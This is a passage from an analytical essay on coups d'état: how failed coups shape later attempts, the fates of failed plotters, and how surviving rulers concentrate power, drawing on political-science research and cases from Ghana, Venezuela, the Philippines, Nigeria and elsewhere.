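The political scientist Andrew Little adds learning to the idea of coordination in *Coordination, Learning, and Coups* (2017). He imagines an army of many officers, each of whom wants to join a coup only if others do. If the ruler survives an early attempt, the officers learn that he is fairly strong, and each knows that the others have learned it too. They may then never rebel, however unhappy they become, because each expects the others not to. This helps explain why new regimes are especially prone to coups. It also means that discontent can be a poor guide to the risk of a coup once a regime has survived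 its early turmoil.

A simple example shows how much people can learn from a failed coup. Suppose a ruler falls if a large enough share of the officers join a coup, but nobody knows how large. Before the first attempt, the required share seems equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent. Half the officers join, and the coup fails. Everybody now knows that it takes more than half, so a second attempt of the same size will fail if the ruler's strength hasn't changed. An attempt with 60 percent of the officers would have had a 60 percent chance of success before the first coup. Now it has only a 20 percent chance, because it succeeds only if the required share is between 50 and 60 percent, a fifth of the remaining range.

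*Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) presents a more general model, which economists also apply to bank runs and currency attacks. Each person receives private, imperfect information about the regime's strength, then decides whether to attack. If the regime survives, everyone becomes more confident in its strength. From then on, it is always possible that nobody attacks again, and if people never receive new information, that is the only possible outcome.

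People may attack again after a failed coup because they have learned more about the regime. As they gradually learn more, they rely less on the lesson of the first failure and on their original beliefs. A new attack is therefore most likely to become possible if they originally thought the regime was strong. The larger the failed attack, the more they must learn before they will risk another. The quiet period that follows a failure can end suddenly, even if the regime's strength has not changed. It can also end when the regime visibly weakens.

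These theories don't fit easily with the coup trap, in which the risk of another coup is highest soon after a coup and then fades. Angeletos and colleagues would expect a lull after a large failed attack. The theories and the trap can be reconciled if most of the trap comes from successful coups, which put a new, untested ruler in charge. The theories are also hard to refute. Little's model has other outcomes in which attempts continue after the first one fails, so it is consistent with either a long peace or another coup.

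#### A strong ruler or bad luck

In the example with the officers, an attack fails only because the ruler was too strong for it. Real coups also fail by accident, sometimes narrowly. The political scientist Harvey Kebschull called his 1994 article on the lessons of failed coups *Operation "Just Missed"*. If plotters lost only through bad luck, their next attempt may have as good a chance as the last one did.

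The German officers who tried to overthrow Hitler on 20 July 1944 depended heavily on luck. Orbach writes that the conspirators and their opponents agreed that the army would not turn on Hitler while he lived. Their bomb did not kill him, but for a few hours, while his fate was uncertain, the plotters persuaded many officers that the whole army was with them. Once Joseph Goebbels announced on the radio that Hitler was alive, even supporters began to desert.

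Plotters can rarely tell how much of a failure was luck, but they can revise their estimate of the ruler's strength. Suppose that a ruler is equally likely to be weak or strong, and that a coup has a 60 percent chance of success against a weak ruler and a 10 percent chance against a strong one. The first attempt then has a 35 percent chance of success. If it fails, the chance that the ruler is weak falls from 50 to about 31 percent, because weak rulers survive coups less often. The chance of success falls to about 25 percent on the second attempt, 18 percent on the third and 14 percent on the fourth.

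Comparing these figures with the thresholds in the first table shows how many times each plotter will try. The plotter who is safe if he waits needs a 50 percent chance of success, so he never starts. The one who expects a purge needs 30 percent, so he tries once and stops. The one who expects a pardon needs about 17 percent, so he tries three times and stops. All three hold the same beliefs about the ruler and differ only in what they stand to lose. Real plotters who failed have faced very different punishments.

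Other officers must also believe the failure was bad luck. A plotter might know his coup collapsed because a radio broke, but if the officers he needs think the army rejected him, they will stay away next time. He has an obvious motive to blame the radio, so they may not believe him.

### How the ruler's position changes

After a failed coup, the ruler can make the next one harder. Defence in Depth's *How do Military Coups Fail?* (2016) describes several methods. He can cancel routine exercises, which plotters use as cover for moving troops, or stop issuing ammunition. He can also build a loyal rival force with better weapons and training than the regular army. A ruler who expects no coup has less reason to take these precautions, so a visible failure makes it harder for the next plotters to surprise him.

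Plotters who back out before they act may lose much less than those who try and fail. Japan's Cherry Blossom Society, a group of mid-ranking officers, plotted two coups in the early 1930s. They planned to kill the country's political leaders with naval bombers and poison gas. Both times they gave up when senior generals withdrew their support or prepared to resist. Abandoning the first plot did not stop them from planning the second. Most datasets of coup attempts would leave out both plots, so counts of visible failures may miss some of the people most able to try again.

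A ruler can also grow stronger without a failed coup to alert him. In *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, Svolik (2009) studies the conflict between a dictator and the allies he depends on. The dictator wants to take power from them, and they can deter him by threatening a coup. But they cannot see everything he does, and a coup is too risky to launch on every suspicion, so he can gain power in small steps. Svolik calls a dictatorship contested while the allies' threat still restrains the dictator, and established once he has so much power that the threat is no longer credible.

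Rulers who survive their early years become harder to remove in both Little's model and Svolik's, but for different reasons. In Little's model, officers learn how strong the ruler is, though he may be no stronger than before, while in Svolik's the balance of power shifts in his favour. A third possibility is that weak rulers fall early and those who last were strong from the start. These three explanations are hard to tell apart using records of how long rulers stay in office.

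They also have opposite implications for when to try again. If the ruler is gaining power every month, plotters have reason to hurry, before he becomes too strong to challenge. If other officers have lost faith in the plotters, it may be better to wait until the ruler stumbles or new information changes the officers' minds. Collier and Hoeffler's African evidence slightly favours waiting, since attempts there succeeded more often after a longer gap.

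### Five tries at a 20 percent chance

The next table shows how much retries help a plotter whose first attempt has a 20 percent chance of success. The numbers are hypothetical. Each column gives his chance of having succeeded by that attempt.

| Attempts, at most | Nothing changes | His chance halves after each failure | Four in five failures end his career |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
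| 2 | 36% | 28% | 23% |
| 3 | 49% | 32% | 24% |
| 4 | 59% | 33% | 24% |
| 5 | 67% | 34% | 24% |

If a plotter's chance of success stays at 20 percent per attempt, his chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. If the ruler's precautions and the officers' doubts halve his chance after each failure, the five attempts have chances of 20, 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25 percent, and his chance of succeeding at least once is about 34 percent.

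In the last column, his chance of success at each attempt stays at 20 percent, but he seldom gets to make another. He has an 80 percent chance of failing the first time and keeps his career after one failure in five, so he has only a 16 percent chance of making a second attempt. That attempt adds 3.2 percentage points to his chance of ever succeeding, and the remaining three together add less than one point. Even with unlimited attempts, his overall chance would stay at about 24 percent here and reach only about 35 percent in the halving case.

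The first column can also be misleading when nobody knows how strong the ruler is. Suppose one ruler in three is weak and would fall to 60 percent of attempts, while the other two would never fall. The first attempt still has a 20 percent chance of success on average. Five attempts would almost certainly bring down a weak ruler but never a strong one, so the overall chance is 33 percent, half of what the simple calculation gives. Repetition helps much less when the same obstacle blocks every attempt, even if, as in this example, no ruler has taken any precautions.

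A plotter who weighed his chances would not always make all five attempts. In the halving case, his second attempt has a 10 percent chance of success. A plotter who expects a pardon needs a chance of about 17 percent to try again, so he would stop after one failure. If he also expected to lose 10 by waiting, he would need only about 8 percent. He would then make a second attempt but not a third, which has a 5 percent chance.

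The last column describes one plotter's prospects, but the ruler's prospects are worse because new plotters can replace those he destroys. If each new group had the same 20 percent chance of success, he would have a 67 percent chance of falling within five attempts. Severe punishment can prevent nearly all retries by the same people and still leave the country with one coup attempt after another.

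## What happens to plotters who fail, and who makes the next attempt?

Most leaders of failed coups survive, and many of their fellow plotters escape severe punishment. *Bolsonaro Joins a Rogues’ Gallery of Coup Plotters* (Chin and Wright, Portside, 2025) cites a recent estimate that 40 percent of coup conspirators get off fairly lightly, but doesn't name the study behind it. The main coup datasets have no figure for how many plotters try again. In the best-known cases, the next attempt often came from someone else, either an ally of the failed plotters whom the ruler hadn't caught or a rival with other aims.

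### Execution, prison, exile and return

Some plotters die during the attempt. Christian Malanga, an exiled former army captain, died in a shootout in May 2024 after leading an attack on the government of the Democratic Republic of Congo. His American accomplices ended up with life sentences. Plotters usually fare worse when no independent court tries them. Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, executed more than a dozen junior officers and civilians in 1978 over an alleged plot.

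Other countries have rarely punished plotters. Brazil had at least fifteen coups or coup attempts after 1889 but convicted no coup leader until September 2025, according to Inter-American Dialogue's *After Bolsonaro’s Conviction, a New, Uncertain Phase for Brazil’s Democracy*. That month, its Supreme Court sentenced former president Jair Bolsonaro to 27 years and three months in prison for plotting to overturn his election defeat.

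Rulers often send plotters abroad, which keeps them away from their supporters, and some plotters leave on their own. A data appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* describes failed coups from 1970 to 2006 one by one, including one in Haiti whose leader fled. In April 1970 Colonel Octave Cayard shelled the presidential palace from three coast guard ships. When no wider revolt followed, he sailed to the American base at Guantánamo with 118 crewmen, and all but one of them obtained asylum in the United States. Haitian authorities arrested scores of the rebels' relatives.

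In April 1989 four Haitian officers kidnapped the country's ruler, General Prosper Avril, and drove him to the airport to deport him. His guards rescued him, and two days later he deported three of the officers. One of the four, Philippe Biamby, later returned from exile, rejoined the army and became a leader of the junta that took power in September 1991.

No dataset gives a full breakdown of what happens to failed plotters, but *To Purge or Not to Purge?* (Goldring and Matthews, 2021) has data on a related group, members of the ruling elite in 16 dictatorships between 1922 and 2020. Rulers who purged them could dismiss, exile, imprison or execute them, and most often chose prison. Goldring and Matthews argue that prison is the safest choice when the victim is powerful, because someone who is free or in exile can stay in touch with supporters inside the regime, and an execution may provoke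 those supporters to act. They found moderate evidence that rulers favour prison over execution for the most dangerous members of the elite, those who had held office since the regime began. Many of the people studied had never joined a coup, so the pattern may differ for plotters caught in an armed attempt.

A punishment can also change years later. Saudi Arabia's King Salman dismissed his crown prince, Muhammad bin Nayef, in 2017 without jailing him. Goldring and Matthews recount in *The Logic of Autocratic Purges* that the authorities arrested him in March 2020 and charged him with treason. A dataset that recorded only his first punishment would list him as dismissed.

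#### Why nobody can say how many try again

None of the main datasets tracks what happens to plotters over the rest of their lives after a failed coup. Eschenauer-Engler and Herre record the rank of coup leaders, but their summary of the data does not mention the leaders' fates. The Cline Center records what happens to the leader whom a coup removes. The Center for Systemic Peace's *Coup Data Codebook 2015* (2015) describes a list that names coup leaders, but the list counts executed plotters together with everyone else who died as a result of the coup. Chin and Wright have documented the fates of hundreds of coup leaders in a historical dictionary, so much of the raw material for a count exists, but someone would still have to turn it into data.

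The rule that an attempt must come from inside the state also hides some retries from the data, because a plotter whom the ruler has dismissed is no longer inside the state. *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* requires at least one participant to be serving in the armed forces at the time, and officers who have already lost their posts or defected do not qualify. A dismissed officer's second attempt therefore counts if he recruits serving soldiers, but not if he comes back with only civilians and fellow exiles.

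### Who makes the next attempt

A failed coup can leave many sympathisers in the armed forces. The ruler can easily identify the officers who took part, but those who were waiting to see how it went may look the same as loyal ones. In Haiti, for example, plotters kidnapped the ruler, Avril, in a failed coup in April 1989. Three days later, on 5 April, army units that two of the plotters had commanded also rebelled, and Avril defeated them too.

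After a failed coup, rulers often have to guess who was involved. In *The Morning After*, Bokobza and colleagues examined which ministers dictators dismiss. They expected ministers in important posts to be at greater risk, and long service or membership of the ruler's party to protect them. These are reasonable signs of how dangerous or loyal a minister is, but they aren't evidence that he joined the plot, so a ruler could keep a long-serving conspirator and dismiss an innocent newcomer.

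Rivals may have had nothing to do with the earlier attempt, or may even have fought against it. Sudan's Burhan is one example. Powell, Smith and Chacha (2019), in *Failed coups, democratization, and authoritarian entrenchment*, describe several others, all of which followed a successful coup or uprising:

- In Mali, Captain Amadou Sanogo's soldiers seized power in March 2012. Just over a month later the presidential guard, an old rival of theirs, tried to remove them. It failed, and Sanogo's side massacred many of its members.
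- In Madagascar, two officers who had helped Andry Rajoelina take power in 2009 turned on him in November 2010. They found too little support in the army and surrendered after three days.
- In Burkina Faso, protests and the army forced out President Blaise Compaoré in 2014. General Gilbert Diendéré, who was loyal to Compaoré, overthrew the transitional government in September 2015 but had to give up power a week later.

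Punishing an earlier group of plotters would not have stopped any of these three attempts. The men in Madagascar had been on the winning side in 2009, and the other two groups were defending positions that the change of power threatened.

Attempts also come from deposed rulers. Ferdinand Marcos, who lost power in the Philippines in 1986, organised coup plots from exile but never returned to office. David Dacko returned to power in the Central African Republic in 1979 with the help of French troops. Both men wanted to regain power they had once held, a motive that most failed plotters lack.

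### Three plotters who came back

#### Jerry Rawlings

Rawlings, a flight lieutenant in Ghana's air force, led a failed mutiny on 15 May 1979. Frederick Akuffo's government arrested him and put him before a court martial, where he faced a possible death sentence. Soldiers then freed him and overthrew the government. Rawlings's new regime executed Akuffo and two other former military rulers, but it let a planned election go ahead and handed power to the winner, Hilla Limann. Rawlings overthrew Limann in December 1981 and ruled until 2001.

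Sources disagree about how long he spent in custody. Powell and colleagues date the successful coup to 5 July 1979, seven weeks after the mutiny, while *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* dates it to 4 June. The June date must be right, because Powell and colleagues themselves cite a New York Times report of 6 June in which the rebel officers say they are in control. Powell and colleagues may have confused the date with that of an earlier coup in Ghana, on 5 July 1978.

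Rawlings therefore went from a failed coup to power in 20 days, but he did not start the second attempt. He was in a cell when it began, and it succeeded because his allies were still free. His 1981 coup wasn't a retry either, since his previous one had succeeded.

#### Hugo Chávez

Chávez, a lieutenant colonel, led an attempt to overthrow Venezuela's President Carlos Andrés Pérez on 4 February 1992. When it failed in the capital, the government let him speak on television to tell his remaining troops to surrender. He told them they had not achieved their goals "for now", and the broadcast made him famous. On 27 November, while he was in prison, other officers opposed to Pérez tried again and failed.

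President Rafael Caldera ended the case against Chávez in March 1994 and freed him after about two years in prison, which is usually called a pardon. Chávez's movement refused to take part in elections until 1997, and he won the presidency in December 1998. He had led only one of the two failed coups and never attempted another, but his career shows that a freed plotter can remain a political threat.

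#### Gregorio Honasan

Of the three men, Honasan comes closest to being a serial plotter. In February 1986, as a colonel in the Philippine army, he planned a coup against Marcos with other discontented officers. Marcos discovered the plan, but huge crowds came out to protect the rebels, and Marcos fled the country. Honasan soon turned against the new president, Corazon Aquino, and on 28 August 1987 he led a coup attempt in which more than 50 people died.

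The Philippine army captured Gregorio Honasan in December 1987 and held him on a prison ship in Manila Bay. He escaped in April 1988 with his guards. In December 1989 his group joined officers loyal to Ferdinand Marcos, their old enemy, in the largest coup attempt of Corazon Aquino's presidency. American jets flew over Manila in support of the government, and the coup failed.

Honasan never served a sentence for any of this. A later government made peace with the rebel officers and gave them amnesty, and in 1995 voters elected him to the Senate. Prosecutors accused him of involvement in another mutiny in 2003 but later dropped the case. In 2019 he joined President Rodrigo Duterte's cabinet.

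### How common retries are

The table shows who made the next attempt after six failed coups.

| Country | Failed attempt | Next attempt | Gap | Who made the next attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiti | 2 April 1989 | 5 April 1989 | 3 days | Units that two of the plotters had commanded |
| Ghana | 15 May 1979 | 4 June 1979 | 20 days | Allies, who freed Rawlings and put him in power |
| Sudan | 21 September 2021 | 25 October 2021 | 34 days | The general whose army had stopped the first attempt |
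| Venezuela | 4 February 1992 | 27 November 1992 | Nearly 10 months | Sympathetic officers, with Chávez in prison |
| Philippines | 28 August 1987 | 1 December 1989 | 2 years 3 months | Honasan's group, with officers loyal to Marcos |
| Niger | 31 March 2021 | 26 July 2023 | 2 years 4 months | The commander of the guard that had defended the palace |

The same leader helped launch both attempts only in the Philippines. The two quickest attempts came from allies, who may have had to act before investigators reached them or before a court sentenced their leader. Because these are well-documented cases rather than a random sample, the table can't show how often each kind of attempt happens.

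Chin and Wright write in their Portside article that "a few" leaders of failed coups later came to power. If we take ten as a rough upper limit, that would be about 4 percent of the 247 failed coups in Powell and Thyne's data up to October 2023. The figure would include people like Chávez who won an election, so the share who later took power by force would be lower. It doesn't measure how many tried again and lost.

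People remember Rawlings and Chávez because they ended up ruling their countries, so anyone who judged the danger of failed plotters by such famous cases would badly overestimate it. Suppose that 200 people lead failed coups, 20 of them try again, and 5 of those succeed. Only a quarter of the retries work, and 180 of the plotters never try again. But a reader who has heard of all 5 winners and only 3 of the 15 who failed twice would conclude that most retries work.

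The opposite error is also possible, because counts of attempts leave out plots. Some of the 180 may have been trying all along.

### Harsh punishment and its risks

Cameroon is the clearest example here of harsh punishment followed by calm. On 6 April 1984, members of the Republican Guard, a paramilitary force, tried to overthrow President Paul Biya. Braithwaite and Sudduth (2016) report in *Military purges and the recurrence of civil conflict* that Biya disbanded the guard and put the organisers before a military tribunal, and that most of the officers involved were executed or received long prison sentences. Biya stayed in office for decades without facing a comparable challenge, and won an eighth term in October 2025. Separatists in the English-speaking regions have fought his government since 2017, but they are not insiders trying to take over the state.

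The Cameroon case can't show which part of the punishment mattered. The executions removed the plotters, and disbanding the guard took away the organisation that any remaining allies would have needed. Burkina Faso also dissolved its presidential guard after Diendéré's failed coup in 2015. He received a 20-year prison sentence, but other officers carried out two successful coups in 2022.

The start of the Cameroon case also supports the opposite argument. The guards rebelled partly because they were unhappy about planned cuts to their force, which threatened their jobs. The measures that followed the coup were much harsher than those cuts.

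Research on purges is also mixed. Braithwaite and Sudduth studied dictatorships that had already had a civil conflict, using 1,024 country-years between 1969 and 2003. Purges in general had no clear effect on whether fighting broke out again, but when a ruler removed senior figures such as army chiefs or defence ministers, the risk of renewed conflict was 75 percent lower the following year. The researchers argue that such a purge shows potential rebels that the ruler is strong enough to get away with it.

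That result may overstate the protection that purges give. Sudduth argues elsewhere that rulers tend to purge powerful rivals when they already feel safe, so their safety may explain both the purge and the peace that follows. Braithwaite and Sudduth also measured armed conflict with at least 25 battle deaths a year, and many coups cause no battle deaths.

Bove and Rivera study coups directly and argue that purges make them more likely. Goldring and Matthews likewise write that rulers who execute challengers often face coups or assassination attempts, because the survivors conclude that nobody is safe. Here too, cause and effect could be reversed, since a ruler with many enemies has more people to execute. But both sets of findings can be right, because a purge may look like a sign of strength to rebels in the countryside even if it makes officers in the capital fear they are next.

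#### Punishing the right people

Whether harsh punishment deters coups depends heavily on how many innocent people also suffer it. In the threshold formula, an officer who would gain 100 from success and lose 100 from failure needs a 50 percent chance of success if he is safe when he waits. If the punishment triples to 300, he needs 75 percent. But if the ruler also inflicts the tripled punishment on four in ten officers who did nothing, the officer loses an average of 120 by waiting, and the chance he needs falls to 45 percent, which is lower than under the milder ruler who punished only the guilty.

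At the same rate of error, the original punishment would have left the officer needing only a 30 percent chance of success. So in this example severity still deters him, and the ruler's mistakes weaken the deterrent. In practice, severity and error may be hard to separate, because a frightened ruler who wants quick results is likely to arrest more people on weaker evidence.

#### What leniency costs

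The argument against leniency is that it makes a failed coup less risky for the plotters. Chin and Wright add in a Portside article that punishing failed plotters avoids a common problem with punishing dictators, who have a reason to stay in power if they expect prison. Failed plotters have no office to hold on to. Chin and Wright also write that failed coup leaders who escape punishment are more likely to return to politics, but they give no figures.

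Their argument applies best after the plotters have surrendered. Before then, plotters may still hold hostages, a barracks or a television station, and those who expect execution have little reason to give up. Diendéré was holding power in Burkina Faso when he negotiated the terms of his surrender in 2015. A ruler may have to choose between long prison sentences for the plotters and a quick end to the fighting.

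The three comeback cases are weak evidence that pardons lead to more coups. Rawlings returned by force after soldiers broke him out of custody, and Honasan escaped before his 1989 attempt. Chávez was pardoned, but he returned by winning an election. A pardon may still encourage other people by showing them that a failed coup need not end a career.

### The trials over Nigeria's alleged plot

Nigeria is now deciding how to treat people it accuses of planning a coup. In late September 2025, the army began arresting officers over an alleged plot against President Bola Tinubu. Many Nigerians thought the government had made it up. The military first described the arrests as a routine disciplinary matter, but later confirmed that it was investigating a coup plot. Premium Times' *Coup Series Round-Up* (2026) summarises the Nigerian newspaper's 16-part series, which is based on about 7,400 pages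 of investigation records.

The alleged leader is Colonel Mohammed Ma'aji, an infantry officer aged 50. In a statement to investigators, he said he and others had planned a coup in 2023 and shelved it because they lacked money, equipment and people. The army refused him promotion to brigadier general that year and again in 2024, and he said his disappointment helped persuade him to revive the plan. He also cited corruption, insecurity and the poor treatment of soldiers.

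If his account is true, this was the same man's second plot, although not a retry of a failed coup. He had launched nothing in 2023, so he had lost little and was free to start again. Haiti's Cayard had a similar history. He had helped plan to take over the government the summer before his attempt, when the dictator François Duvalier had a heart attack.

The government has acted against many people besides the alleged leader. It had arrested 40 people by February 2026, starting with 16 serving officers, according to Premium Times' *Why I Planned Coup Against Tinubu* (2026). Tinubu replaced the heads of the armed forces within weeks of the first arrests. In April prosecutors brought 13 charges against six people in a civilian court, including a retired major general, a police inspector and an electrician at the presidential villa. Ma'aji and the other serving officers went before a court martial.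 Both sets of trials were continuing in August 2026.

The trials may depend on the defendants' statements to military investigators. Several defendants in the civilian court said their statements were not voluntary, and the judge ordered a separate hearing on this before deciding whether to admit them. The trials will test whether the state can tell plotters from bystanders. If courts convict people on forced confessions, other officers will learn that staying out of a plot may not protect them. But real plotters could go free and keep their contacts if the courts reject the statements and the cases collapse.

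Ma'aji's arrest may also make later arrests harder. Premium Times reports that the authorities exploited his hopes of promotion to lure him to the barracks, where he expected to discuss his career with the chief of army staff. They captured him without a fight. Now that the story has been published, the next officer with something to hide may treat an invitation from headquarters as a signal to run or to strike first.

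## When does a failed coup strengthen the ruler?

On average, a dictator who survives a coup attempt and stays in office has more power two years later than he had before it. He learns from the attempt whom he can't trust, and for a while nobody is well placed to stop him from removing them. He may gain less if someone else defeated the plotters, or if the grievance behind the coup is common throughout the army and remains after he punishes those involved.

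### How surviving a coup frees a ruler

A dictator governs through generals, ministers and party officials who could overthrow him. Of 303 dictators who lost power unconstitutionally between 1946 and 2008, 205 fell to coups, according to Svolik's figures in Jun Koga Sudduth's doctoral dissertation, *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships* (Koga, 2013). The threat of a coup limits what a dictator can do. In Svolik's model, he escapes those limits through small steps that his allies can't see. But some of the most useful steps are impossible to hide, such as giving his cousin command of the capital's garrison or creating a guard that answers only to him. In normal times, such a move could provoke the coup he is trying to prevent.

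A failed coup lets a ruler strengthen his position openly. Insiders in a dictatorship normally hide their discontent because the ruler rewards loyalty and punishes complaint. A coup forces many of them to choose a side within hours, and the ruler learns which officers, units and factions are against him.

A failed coup also gives the ruler an excuse to remove the plotters, along with rivals who had no part in it. In January 1975 Captain Janvier Assogba led a badly prepared attack on the government of Mathieu Kérékou in Benin. The regime imprisoned Assogba and sentenced seven plotters to death. In June Kérékou turned on his popular interior minister, Major Michel Aikpe, whose faction he saw as another threat. The regime had Aikpe shot, on the pretext of an affair with Kérékou's wife.

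Once the plotters are in prison or on the run, the threat of a coup is much weaker, because the ruler is on his guard and his remaining opponents have lost the people they would need. They may find new allies in time, so he has good reason to act quickly.

After a failed coup, insiders who stayed out of it may let the ruler take more power, because they have just seen how easily a rival faction could have taken their jobs. Suppose a general's position is worth 60 to him now and would be worth 50 if the ruler took more power. He thinks that unless the ruler does so, there is a 30 percent chance that another faction will seize control and he will lose everything. Resisting the ruler is then worth 0.7 × 60 = 42 to him, while giving way is worth 50, so he gives way.

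The general's choice changes if he thinks the ruler may purge him too. If he counts a purge as a loss of 100, even a 10 percent chance of one lowers the value of giving way to 35. Fear can therefore lead officers to support the ruler or oppose him, depending on whether they fear the rival faction or the ruler more.

A clear defeat of the plotters also makes the ruler look strong, but even a ruler who survives by luck can gain power from a failed coup. Siaka Stevens did so in Sierra Leone. In March 1971 the head of his army, Brigadier John Bangura, came close to overthrowing him. Stevens went into hiding until other senior officers turned on Bangura and arrested him. Within a week Stevens had signed a defence pact with Guinea, and the first of 200 to 300 Guinean soldiers had arrived to protect him. Within a month he had proposed a new paramilitary force and pushed through a constitution that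 made him executive president. He also purged officers from Bangura's ethnic group, the Temne. He stayed in power until he retired in 1985.

### How much power rulers gain

The political scientists Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin studied what happened after failed coups in dictatorships in 114 countries between 1946 and 2010. They scored the dictatorships from 0 to 1 on *personalism*, the degree to which a dictator alone controls appointments, the security forces and the ruling party. The score combines eight items, such as whether he promotes officers for loyalty and whether he has created his own paramilitary force. Their main sample has 139 failed coups from Powell and Thyne's list. They found similar results with the Colpus list, which has 176, although the two lists differ on many events.

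Personalism rose by an average of 0.06 in years when the dictator survived a coup attempt, more than six times the average rise of 0.009 in years without an attempt.

They then followed each ruler from three years before a failed coup to three years after it, allowing for differences in income, growth, oil revenue and military spending. In their model, personalism fell from 0.385 to about 0.36 before the coup. It then rose from 0.366 to 0.497 within two years, an increase of 36 percent, and levelled off in the third year.

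After a failed coup, rulers gained power mostly over the security forces. The *Online Appendix for The Rush to Personalize* gives estimates for each of the eight items. A ruler was 8 to 16 percentage points more likely to purge the army, depending on the list of coups, and 10 to 12 points more likely to control appointments to high office. Promotion for loyalty increased most clearly. The ruler's control over the ruling party's executive committee did not change noticeably. Purges alone can't explain the result, because personal control of the security forces still rose when the researchers left purges out of the score.

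Here are four of the cases they describe, with the ruler's score before and after.

| Ruler | Failed coup | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houari Boumédiène, Algeria | December 1967 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Siaka Stevens, Sierra Leone | March 1971 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr, Iraq | June 1973 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Mathieu Kérékou, Benin | January 1975 | 0.23 | 0.65 |

The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, and all four rises are larger than the 0.13 in their model. Kérékou's is especially striking because Benin had gone through nine coup attempts in fifteen years, yet he then dominated a single-party regime that lasted until the end of the Cold War.

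#### The long run

The effect is weaker over longer periods. In yearly data covering only the two years on either side of a failed coup, the estimates range from about 0.07 to 0.12 after adjustment for other factors. With all available years included, the estimates fall to between 0.045 and 0.063, and most are too uncertain to rule out no effect.

One explanation is that dictators who haven't faced a coup attempt catch up, because personalism tends to rise the longer a ruler stays in office. A failed coup may let a ruler gain in two years the power that would otherwise have taken him ten, without leaving him much more powerful in the end.

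#### Which came first?

Rulers who concentrate power in their own hands may provoke coups, so personalism and failed coups could be correlated even if the coups had no effect on personalism. To check this, Timoneda and colleagues tested whether failed coups were linked to personalism scores in earlier and later years. They found a link to higher scores one, two and three years after a failed coup, but no clear link to scores in the years before.

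These yearly scores are useful evidence, but events can move much faster. In 1967 Boumédiène stopped calling meetings of Algeria's ruling council, where his rivals outnumbered him. On 10 December he dismissed or reassigned five of its members. Colonel Tahar Zbiri, the head of the army, sent tanks towards Algiers on the night of 14 December, and loyal units drove them back. Boumédiène's power grab started before the coup attempt and helped cause it, but anyone relying on yearly scores would attribute all of that year's change to the failed coup.

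The researchers also found that personalism fell sharply after a failed assassination attempt, then slowly recovered, and that it dipped slightly after a civil war began. An excuse to take more power therefore doesn't seem to be enough, since an assassination attempt should provide one as well as a coup does. Unlike a failed coup, an attack by a lone gunman doesn't show the ruler which generals are disloyal or threaten the other insiders' jobs.

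### The rulers missing from the comparison

Timoneda and colleagues used synthetic control to estimate how much of the rise the failed coups caused. This method combines several real cases into an artificial comparison case, weighting them to match the cases being studied before the failed coup. Any gap that opens between the two afterwards is the estimated effect.

One study compared 23 rulers who had survived a failed coup with a group drawn from 39 rulers who had suffered a successful coup but no failed one. The comparison relies on the assumption that the two groups had faced similar dangers, since luck often decides whether a coup works. Their scores were similar before the failed coup, but a year after it the survivors' average was 0.06 higher.

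But the researchers left out any ruler who was overthrown in a coup within three years of the failed one, because they needed rulers who stayed in power long enough to measure. This excludes many of the rulers whom a failed coup might have weakened.

In a hypothetical group of ten dictators who survive a coup attempt, each starts with a score of 0.37. Six purge their rivals and reach 0.50. The other four gain nothing, and a second coup removes them within the year. The average gain among the dictators still in office two years later is 0.13, but this excludes the four who lost power, perhaps because the first attempt showed others how weak they were.

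The comparison group has the opposite problem, because it consists of rulers who lost power to a coup. They may have been slower to build up personal control, which could be why they fell. Part of the 0.06 gap may therefore be a difference between survivors and losers that failed coups did not cause.

There is good evidence that dictators who stay in office after a failed coup take more power soon afterwards. Whether the failed coup also makes them safer is a separate question, and answering it requires studying how long rulers last.

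### Do purges keep rulers in office?

*Leader survival and purges after a failed coup d’état* (Easton and Siverson, 2018) measured how severely rulers punished people after a failed coup and how long those rulers then stayed in power. Dictators who carried out harsher purges lasted longer. Democratic leaders gained nothing from purges, and changing the military budget did not help leaders stay in office either.

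A democratic leader has fewer ways to take advantage of a failed coup. Courts can release people he arrests without evidence, and voters may remove him at the next election even if his generals are loyal. Easton and Siverson's result suggests that a failed coup entrenches a leader only if he is free to exploit it.

As with Braithwaite and Sudduth's result on purges, the rulers who purged hardest may already have been the strongest. Timing could also make purges seem more protective than they are. A dictator who falls a week after a failed coup has had no time for a large purge, so he will look like a lenient ruler who was quickly overthrown unless the researcher allows for this.

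#### When it is safe to purge

Sudduth's dissertation calls removing powerful rivals a "double-edged sword" because it makes a future coup harder, but the rivals may strike as soon as they see their removal coming. She therefore expects dictators to wait until their rivals are momentarily weak.

Suppose a ruler has a 30 percent chance of losing power to a coup over the next few years, and a purge would cut that to 10 percent. In normal times the purge itself has a 25 percent chance of provoking a successful coup. His total risk if he goes ahead is

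25% + 75% × 10% = 32.5%,

so he is slightly safer if he leaves his rivals alone. After a failed coup, the chance of a successful backlash falls to 5 percent. His total risk is now 5% + 95% × 10% = 14.5 percent, less than half of what it would be if he did nothing.

Sudduth argues that dictators purge the military least when they are in the greatest danger, because that may be when they can least risk provoking their generals. The common view had been that they purge most at such times. She tested her argument on purges by 438 dictators in 110 countries between 1969 and 2003, and reports strong support for it.

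The same reasoning applies to a ruler who has just taken power in a coup. *Brothers in Arms No Longer* (Goldring and Matthews, 2023) cites Sudduth's finding that such rulers face a lower risk of another coup at first, and notes that this seems to conflict with the coup trap. Londregan and Poole had found that a successful coup raised the risk of another for up to six years. Both findings may be compatible if the new ruler's allies stay united for a few months and then begin to quarrel.

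#### Which ministers go

Bokobza and colleagues found that dictators were more likely to dismiss cabinet ministers after a failed coup. As the researchers had expected, high-ranking ministers and those in strategic posts, such as defence, were most at risk, and rulers tended to keep loyal and long-serving ministers.

This pattern fits a ruler trying to prevent the next coup, because a defence minister can do far more damage than a minister of culture. But power does not always lie in the cabinet. Goldring and Matthews point out that the Soviet cabinet was full of technical administrators, so a study of Soviet ministers would miss purges in the Communist Party's leadership.

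### Three failed coups against Gaddafi

Libya's Muammar Gaddafi survived three coup attempts and tightened his control after each. He had taken power in 1969 with a group of young officers, who ruled together through a twelve-member Revolutionary Command Council. He then seemed to step back, giving up the post of prime minister in 1972 and his remaining administrative duties in 1974, though he still commanded the armed forces.

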